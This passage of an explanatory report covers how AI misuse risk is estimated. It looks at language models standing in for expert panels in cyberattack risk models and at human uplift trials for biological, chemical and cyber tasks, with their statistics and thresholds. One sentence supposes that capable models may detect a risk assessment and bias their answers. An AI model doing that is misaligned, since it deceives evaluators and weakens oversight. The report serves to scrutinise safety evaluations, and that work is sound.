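A language model can also replace the experts in a structured elicitation. For eight of SaferAI's nine cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, each with a written profile. One was a "red team operator", who breaks into companies' systems to test their defences and cares about what works in practice. In each role, Claude first analysed what an AI that could solve a given benchmark task would be able to do. It then proposed a range, checked it for over- and underconfidence, considered what the estimate would imply in the real world and gave a final answer. The analysts averaged the five answers. They used only one round because a second had not improved the estimates in early trials. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

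SaferAI's human panel had already estimated the probabilities and quantities in the ransomware model, so Murray and colleagues had the simulated experts estimate them too. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower than the panel's, by as much as 70%.

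The panels' agreement on probabilities does not show that they agree on how much risk AI adds, because both started from the same baseline. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, and the humans estimate 66% with AI while the model estimates 62%, the two answers are only about 6% apart. But the increase attributed to AI is six percentage points in the humans' estimate and two in the model's, a threefold difference in marginal risk.

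The gaps in the quantities matter even more, because the model multiplies them together. If the number of criminal groups and the number of attacks per group are both 70% lower, the total risk is 91% lower. In the full ransomware model, the humans sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues warn that language models' estimates may be consistently too low, which would also affect the other eight risk models.

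The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suspect that the five profiles were too similar, though the result could reflect real agreement. The human panel became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, and saw a growing chance of very large losses, but the simulated panel showed no clear pattern of this kind.

Sometimes the simulated experts' estimate of the risk fell as the benchmark task got harder. This makes little sense, because under the instructions the AI could solve every task up to and including the one named. The model's estimates may have depended on how relevant each task seemed to the attack. Murray and colleagues also suggest that their ranking of the tasks may be wrong, or that the humans gave steadily rising answers because they saw all the tasks at once. Showing the model all the tasks together would help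 distinguish these explanations.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the results even imply that current AI lowers the total risk. The model's written reasons were that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and get in their way. But part of the drop comes from how the model handled uncertainty. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a type of distribution whose mean is:

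mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Murray and colleagues found that the model often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean. For example, suppose the baseline for a ransom is a best guess of $100,000 with a range from $50,000 to $1 million, which gives a mean of about $242,000. If the simulated expert raises the best guess to $110,000 but gives a range of $80,000 to $150,000, the mean falls to about $112,000. The calculated risk drops by more than half, even though the expert predicted larger ransoms.

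SaferAI's other checks mostly tested whether the estimates were coherent. For example, Murray and colleagues had the model estimate uplift from two different cybersecurity benchmarks, using the real scores of the same AI models on both. The paired estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. An estimator could pass this test while being wrong by the same amount both times.

### Testing a simulated panel on known answers

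In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels against both facts and people. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyberattack study, so the two projects are not fully independent. In the Delphi process they used, a language model simulates five experts and the mediator who summarises their answers between rounds. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware elicitation took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

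For the factual test, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one score, showed the panel the rest along with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to predict the hidden score. Across the three benchmarks, the correlation between the two models' predictions and the true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores.

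These predictions came from a single round without a mediator, so they provide little evidence about whether the Delphi procedure itself helps. Part of the forecasting was also easy. One benchmark, BountyBench, separately scores finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, and most agents are much better at fixing flaws than at finding them. Predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged about 0.71.

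The panels were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

They then compared the panels with SaferAI's human experts. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 percentage points from those of the more worried of the two human groups, while the human groups' estimates were nearly 17 points apart. The simulated panels' probabilities in the ransomware study were also close to the humans'. The table shows the panels' median answers for two quantities in that study, assuming the most capable AI. The last row is the product of the two.

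| | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Switching from one language model to the other multiplies the estimated number of attacks by 19. The panels' reasons don't explain the gap, because both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as police attention and a saturated market. Analysts also can't correct for a single known bias, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the humans in SaferAI's study, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones here.

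Changing the profile a model is given varies the answers much less than changing the model. In the first round of the ransomware study, different profiles on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same profile on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After mediation, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final answers.

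Mediation can hide a real disagreement, as it did with one ambiguous question about ransomware. The worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and noted that 30% of victims pay. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, but did not make clear whether to count victims who pay nothing. The human experts left those victims out, while four of the five simulated experts on each model counted them and started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. In the Claude panel, the one expert who had started near $550,000 then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the higher figure was an outlier. Reconvening a human panel to clarify the question would have been expensive, but when Lorenz and Fritz reworded it for the simulated experts to cover only victims who pay, they all started near $550,000.

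The same ambiguity may have affected SaferAI's simulated experts. An estimate of $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report for quantities. Neither team tested this, but SaferAI could do so by rerunning its estimates with the clearer question.

### Whether the accuracy carries over

The hidden benchmark scores work like seed questions, and here too, skill at predicting them may not extend to the target questions. Predicting an agent's score from the scores of similar agents is mostly interpolation. On one benchmark, the panels made their largest error when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent whose score they were given. Estimating how many criminals a future AI will attract is harder still, because there are no similar cases to interpolate between.

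Accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't always carry over to unknown quantities. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both predicted benchmark scores with correlations above 0.9, yet their estimates of the number of criminal groups differ by a factor of 6.5, so at least one estimate must be far from the truth. Lorenz and Fritz consider accuracy on known answers necessary for trusting a panel, but not final proof that it can be trusted.

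Language models do have one advantage over people here, because they can answer the hundreds of seed questions needed to test estimates of very small probabilities. But it is hard to find that many suitable questions about misuse whose answers are independent of one another and that the model hasn't already seen.

### What the model may already have seen

A model can appear to forecast well if its training data included the answers. Two of Lorenz and Fritz's three benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended, but an early version of the third, Cybench, came out before. When they asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without any other information, the average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. When they used only scores published after each model's training data ended, the errors were slightly higher than in the main test, at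 5.3 and 6.7 points, so memory explains little of the models' accuracy.

Some of the answers may instead have leaked in through the evidence. The description of Claude 4 Opus that Lorenz and Fritz prepared for the Cybench test mentions its "higher success rate". If the panel read this while predicting that model's score, it had a hint about the result it was supposed to predict. Repeating the test with descriptions that don't mention performance would show how much such hints affect the predictions.

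Training data also affects comparisons with human experts. The two SaferAI studies appeared after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so these models could not have copied the panels' answers. Newer models may have been trained on both studies, so if they agree with the experts, they may only be repeating them. Organisers can avoid this by collecting the model's estimates before they publish the human ones. Models don't always match expert answers that could have been in their training data. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 elicitation about melting ice sheets, which both models could have been trained on. For 2050 under strong warming, both estimated the resulting rise in sea level at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' median of 120.

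### Models judging models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several SaferAI researchers, drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, some of whom worried about replacing experts with language models. The paper accepts that the models' estimates can be coherent and plausible but notes that nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. It also raises a problem of circularity, since the estimator has the same kind of design as the system it assesses. A blind spot shared by developers and models about what AI can do could affect both the system and the estimate of its danger. More capable models may also detect that they are being used in a risk assessment and bias their answers.

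Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even where a model forecasts equally well. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that an analyst could use language models from several developers to estimate every factor in the risk model, then ask human experts to estimate the factors on which the language models' estimates differ most. In the ransomware study, those would be the number of criminal groups and how often they attack. The analyst would still need people to check a sample of the other factors, because models trained on similar data can make the same errors.

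## Trials of planning and computer tasks

Panels of people or language models can only estimate how much an AI model would help someone cause harm. An uplift trial measures that help by comparing how well people perform with and without a model. Researchers cannot let volunteers carry out a real attack, so many trials use desk tasks, such as answering technical questions or writing a plan for experts to grade.

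### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign people to groups at random and give every group the same task. The groups then differ only by chance, and the difference tends to shrink as the groups grow. If participants chose their own group, the ones who picked the model might also be better at research, and researchers would mistake their skill for an effect of the model.

The uplift a trial measures depends on what the control group can use. Controls can usually search the internet but not use AI. Keeping AI from them takes some effort now that search engines show AI-written answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told controls to use a Google setting that hides these answers. The laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) blocked language models on participants' laptops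 and on the network. To measure what a new model adds to older ones, researchers need another group that uses an older model.

Researchers also choose whether to test the model that customers get or a version without safeguards. Suppose 5% of controls succeed at a task, compared with 15% of people who use the unrestricted model. If one person in ten can get past the released model's safeguards, and the rest do no better than controls, 6% of people with the released model succeed. The risk ratio is 3 for the unrestricted model and 1.2 for the released one.

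Experts then grade the work without being told which group it came from, but they may be able to guess, because text written with a model has a recognisable style. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with models were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. Participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try.

### What the result can be used for

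A trial helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one of the four risk factors, but not the number of actors or the harm per success. Researchers can also record how long each task takes, which limits how often people could try.

Most trials also cover only part of an attack. If a model triples the chance of completing one step, the chance of completing the whole attack also triples, provided that the later steps are no harder for the extra people who get through. Those steps may well be harder for them, since they would have failed the earlier one without help.

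Researchers can report the effect as a risk ratio or as a gain in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 3% is a ratio of 3 and a gain of 2 points, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a ratio of 1.5 and a gain of 20 points. Over 1,000 attempts, the first rise adds 20 successes and the second adds 200. The choice also matters when an analyst applies the result to real offenders, whose success rate without AI may differ from that of the trial's participants. If theirs is 0.1%, a ratio of 3 implies 0.3% with the model, but a gain of 2 points implies 2.1%, and the trial can't show which is right.

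### The first trials

Two trials from 2024 found no clear effect. In one, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 15 teams and that the difference in the viability of their plans had a p-value of 0.64. Chance alone could explain that difference, but with so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and some refused requests.

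OpenAI's trial had 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Without such a correction, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The correction also makes a modest real effect harder to detect. Both trials tested models that are several generations old.

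### Novices with several models

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with access could switch between several leading models of mid-2025.

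Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with models, a gain of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.5. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares *p*/(1 − *p*) in the two groups instead of *p*. The table shows what the same odds ratio would mean at other baselines.

| Accuracy without a model | Accuracy with a model, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies | Gain in percentage points |
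|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 |

An analyst who multiplied a 50% success rate by 4.16 would get a probability above 100%.

The effect varied between tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which the epidemic survey also used, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with model access. On a long virology design task, people with models scored 53.4% and controls scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so a model's ability to find the right source helped less. Uplift therefore depends partly on what materials the organisers give participants.

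Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Some of this advantage may have come from extra time, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices could spend up to an hour and a half on most of these questions.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than novices who had models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, the models alone scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. The novices would have done better by copying the best model's answers, but they could not tell which answers to trust. This suggests the trial underestimates what a more practised user could achieve. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people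 add something on open-ended questions, but a few participants had found some of the questions online, which may explain part of the difference.

### Specialists writing a protocol

Anthropic has run several trials with specialists, who need less help to become dangerous, and reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In its main trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme, which includes 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

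Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that people with the model scored an average of 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the average of controls who had only the internet (implying about 0.34 for the controls). The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rising ratios suggest that newer models help more, but the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had only two.

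People using the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared to do worse, averaging a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. They had three days, one fewer than the Opus 4.5 group. The shorter time limit could explain the drop, as could a few weak participants, since each group had only about ten people.

The trial for Claude Mythos Preview made a cleaner comparison. Anthropic reports results for 12 people with Mythos Preview, ten with Opus 4.6 and six with only the internet. The two groups with models had the same three days. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better protocols than the controls. The model working alone averaged 4.0, so here too the people added little or nothing to what the model could do.

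None of the 12 produced a complete protocol. This alone offers limited reassurance, because if the true success rate were 22%, a group of 12 would still have about a 5% chance of having no successes. It is more reassuring that even the best protocol had two critical failures.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a trial of more creative work, in which 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to write reports on new biological methods. Those with Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as those without, but the experts did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

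### Amazon's trial across four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues, who are mostly from Amazon, ran a much larger trial of an unreleased model. Their 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, with the nuclear task limited to acquiring and smuggling material. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. One group planned with the model from the start, and another had only a search engine. A third spent a day planning without the model and then revised the same plan with it. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans, four to six per plan, after facilitators had removed phrases such as "the LLM told me".

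The researchers looked for "material uplift", meaning an improvement that was statistically significant and at least 10% of the length of the scale. The improvement had to appear both among people who started with the model and among those who added it later. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans did not, even though experts rated 69% of the model-assisted ones as having instructions of expert quality or better. Good instructions from a model add less when people can find much of the same information through a search engine.

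In the second comparison, people who revised their plans had both the model and an extra four-hour session, and no group had the extra session without the model. Some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look at the plan. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the two effects.

Amazon retrained the model, updated its content filters and repeated the test, after which the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

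### Grades in place of success

Nobody carried out these plans, so the trials measured only their grades. A doubled score doesn't mean that the chance of success doubled. In Anthropic's virus trial, no participant with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, even though they scored higher than the controls.

The number of critical failures is closer to what an analyst needs, but the chance of success falls steeply as that number rises. If the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely, and the average protocol has *f* of them, the chance of avoiding them all is (1 − *f*/18)^18. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's results and to the two thresholds the company has used for this trial.

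| | Average critical failures | Calculated chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 0.001% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 0.09% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Earlier threshold | 4.5 | 0.6% |
| Current threshold | 1.8 | 15% |

The average number of failures fell by about a third from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while the calculated chance of a sound protocol rose about 27-fold. The calculation mainly shows that a modest change in a grade can mean a large change in the chance of success. The exact percentages are not reliable, because a person who makes one serious mistake is more likely to make others, and someone working in a laboratory could notice and correct some errors. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

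Amazon's graders estimated probabilities directly, which reintroduces the problems of expert elicitation. For the chemical plans made with the model, the technical experts put the chance of releasing the weapon at 11% on average, and the chance of mass casualties also at 11%. These averages imply that almost every release would cause mass casualties. In the records of past plots that Gupta and colleagues cite, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots that led to a release, about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties. The trial's scenario was an attack on a large public event, which would raise the figure, but probably not to nearly 100%. The graders may have based both estimates on the same general impression of each plan.

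Errors like this have less effect on comparisons between groups. If graders overestimate every probability by a factor of two, the ratio between the groups stays the same, but the gain in percentage points doubles.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers usually decide in advance what result would count as a warning. This stops them from explaining away a bad result afterwards, but they still choose the threshold. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had registered two warning signs: an uplift ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. The results were 1.97 and 5.8. If one of the ten people with the model had scored about 0.1 higher, the ratio would have reached 2. A ratio this close to the threshold can't show whether the model's true uplift is above or below it.

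In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the critical-failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, so a model has to help more before it triggers the warning. The 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic made the change before it published the Mythos Preview result, and Opus 4.6 would not have crossed either threshold. Anthropic said the new figure better reflects the obstacles people meet in practice, which is plausible, since a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. But a warning should come before a model is dangerous, and in the calculation above, the new threshold corresponds to roughly one sound protocol in seven.

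Amazon's rule can fail in a different way, by missing a tripling of a small risk. It requires a gain of at least 10 percentage points, on a scale from 0% to 100%, for uplift to count as material. Technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of leading to the weapon's release and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the controls' plans had no chance at all, the gain on both measures would have been under 10 points. The biological plans could still have met the standard on other measures, such as accuracy.

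### Refusals, time and motivation

When a model refuses to help, a trial measures less uplift. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that refusals were lowering scores in its red-teaming and uplift tests, so it used an earlier version without safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused or performed badly on harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions. Using an earlier version can also understate the final model's abilities.

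Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on and report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. They conclude that the safeguards barely reduce misuse. However, the figure comes from a language model's analysis of participants' written comments, and people may not mention every refusal. The same analysis found remarks about refusals from 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model. Some of these participants may have been guessing what a model would have done, but the result casts doubt on how accurately the method counts refusals.

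Participants also differ from offenders, who may care far more about succeeding and can spend months on a plan that a volunteer has to finish in six hours. Scale AI paid its novices $28 or $50 an hour, and most of those doing written tasks earned nothing extra for good answers. Amazon gave its participants a one-page profile of an imaginary attacker to help them play the part. To allow for the time limit, it told graders not to mark plans down for being brief.

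More time would probably raise success rates in both groups, but its effect on the gap between them is unclear. Anthropic's controls did better with four days than with two, so people without a model may partly catch up. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the scores of people with models kept improving on most tests while the controls' scores hardly moved, which suggests a growing gap. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants either a few days or several weeks.

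### Cyberattacks and fraud

For computer crime, a trial can come closer to the real outcome. Volunteers can try to break into a practice network that contains a planted file, and researchers can check who reaches the file instead of relying on graders.

Tests of a model working alone can't replace such a trial. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted a hacking puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 tries. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try would pass about 79% of the time. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target's software may also get 30 tries, but one attacking a live network may set off an alarm on the first failure. The test also has no control group, so it can't show how much better a criminal would do with the model than with existing hacking tools.

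A fraud trial could randomly give some writers a model and have all of them write deceptive messages. The researchers would send these to people who had agreed to take part, and count how many clicked a harmless link. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 10% to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 3,800 recipients in each group. For a rise from 10% to 20%, about 200 would be enough. The trial would actually need more recipients than this, because messages from the same writer tend to succeed or fail together. Recipients who know about the study may be more suspicious than usual.

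The researchers should also time the writers. Suppose people without a model write two messages an hour and 10% of recipients click, while people with a model write ten an hour and 12% click. The risk ratio is only 1.2, but the writers with a model get six times as many clicks per hour. Harm occurs only if the victim then hands over money or a password.

### What developers leave out

Outsiders can check a trial only if the developer publishes enough about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running a human uplift trial. Anthropic has published two different average scores for people who used Opus 4.5 in the virus protocol trial: 0.668 in the Opus 4.5 card and 0.61 in the Opus 4.6 card, which does not explain the difference. If the controls' score did not change, the lower figure would reduce the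 uplift ratio from 1.97 to about 1.8.

The cards for later models contain fewer numbers from controlled comparisons. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model gave non-experts significant uplift on chemical tasks compared with a group that had only the internet, but it gives no scores or group sizes. In a separate exercise, pairs of biologists and AI specialists spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. No team did the task without the model, so the implied speed-up of about 36 times rests on graders' estimates that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

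In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes no control group for its human tests and says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The evidence on chemical weapons included ratings from three experts. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero out of four. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers agree that the model probably falls below Anthropic's threshold for helping experts create new weapons. They object that the decision depends heavily on subjective ratings from a few people, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. They recommend giving all the unpublished data to an outside assessor, who could check the ratings without releasing dangerous details to the public.

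## Trials in the laboratory

Trials of written plans can't test *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Researchers have to put beginners in a real laboratory to find out whether a model can make up for a lack of practice. They use surrogate tasks, which are harmless but require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous ones.

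### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours.

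The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also had a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the supplied materials and machines to use.

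Before the trial began, the researchers preregistered their main outcome, which was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group each sample came from. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure after the trial. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either one.

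Four people with models completed the core tasks, and so did five people without them. The table shows the results for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
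| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The interval for the main outcome is very wide. Models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In percentage points, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). However, the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. Leaving out people who stopped coming can also bias the comparison, since some may have stopped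 because they were failing.

### Why the whole differed from its parts

People with models did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Of the 14 people with models who produced the virus, only four completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine controls who produced it. With numbers this small, one more success among people with models and one fewer among controls would have reversed the result, changing the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.23.

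Success was also concentrated in a few people. Multiplying the controls' success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the controls completed all three. The tasks were not independent, partly because people had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, and partly because someone who is good at one laboratory task tends to be good at others. A risk model that multiplied the three average rates would therefore underestimate the chance of completing all three tasks by a factor of more than five.

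The virus result is also harder to interpret because participants had to do the tasks in order, and more people with models got far enough to attempt that one. Among those who had succeeded at growing cells, 26% with models and 21% without went on to produce the virus, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the people who reached the task with a model's help may have been less skilled than the controls who reached it without one.

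The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. People with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them; the exception was the final step of assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each step were a separate coin toss, in which case one at least this lopsided in the models' favour would happen about once in 180,000 trials. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

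### What the trial could detect

*Power* is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. Active Site's researchers had expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of people with models to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than they had expected from their pilot tests, so the trial had far less power than planned.

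For two groups of *n* people with true success rates *p*₁ without models and *p*₂ with them, power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below:

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] − 1.645

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed difference varies by chance. The cut-off is 1.645 because this was a test for a benefit only, at the 5% level.

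If models truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the difference would be 0.066. With 76 people per group, the standard error is about 0.048, so the difference is 1.37 standard errors. Subtracting 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, leaves −0.27, and a standard normal variable falls below that 39% of the time. The trial would therefore miss a true doubling about six times in ten. The researchers calculated a power of 36% for a slightly smaller effect.

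| True success rate with models | Risk ratio | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 13.2% | 2 | 39% |
| 20% | 3 | 80% |
| 26.4% | 4 | 96% |

Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power. This trial had that much power only if models tripled the success rate to about 20%. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 250 people per group, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take almost 1,300.

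### A null result and a positive estimate

Because only nine people completed the core tasks, the researchers added an unplanned analysis. They pooled the results of all five tasks, which included 279 successes, and adjusted for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are correct, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

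The preregistered result and the pooled estimate are compatible, since the interval around 0.79 easily includes 1.42. Both are also consistent with no effect. The pooled analysis gave an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task, and so about a one in seven chance that they make no difference or make performance worse.

Preregistration prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like best. The pooled analysis uses far more of the data, but the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had succeeded, and 78% of the successes came from the two easiest tasks. Publishing both results is fair if the preregistered one comes first, the pooled one is clearly marked as unplanned, and both are reported with their uncertainty intervals. It would be misleading to say the trial showed that models don't help, or that they raise success by 42%.

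Active Site concludes that a large effect is unlikely. That conclusion is reasonable for beginners using mid-2025 models, but an effect too small for this trial to detect could still add a lot to the expected harm.

### Bad advice and lack of practice

One explanation for the weak effect is that a chatbot can't teach manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

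The models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a reanalysis of the participants' chats and notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right materials from a list, a step that requires no manual skill. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench.

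But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have finished, compared with 18% of controls. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

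Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but only another trial can measure how many more beginners would succeed with the improved advice.

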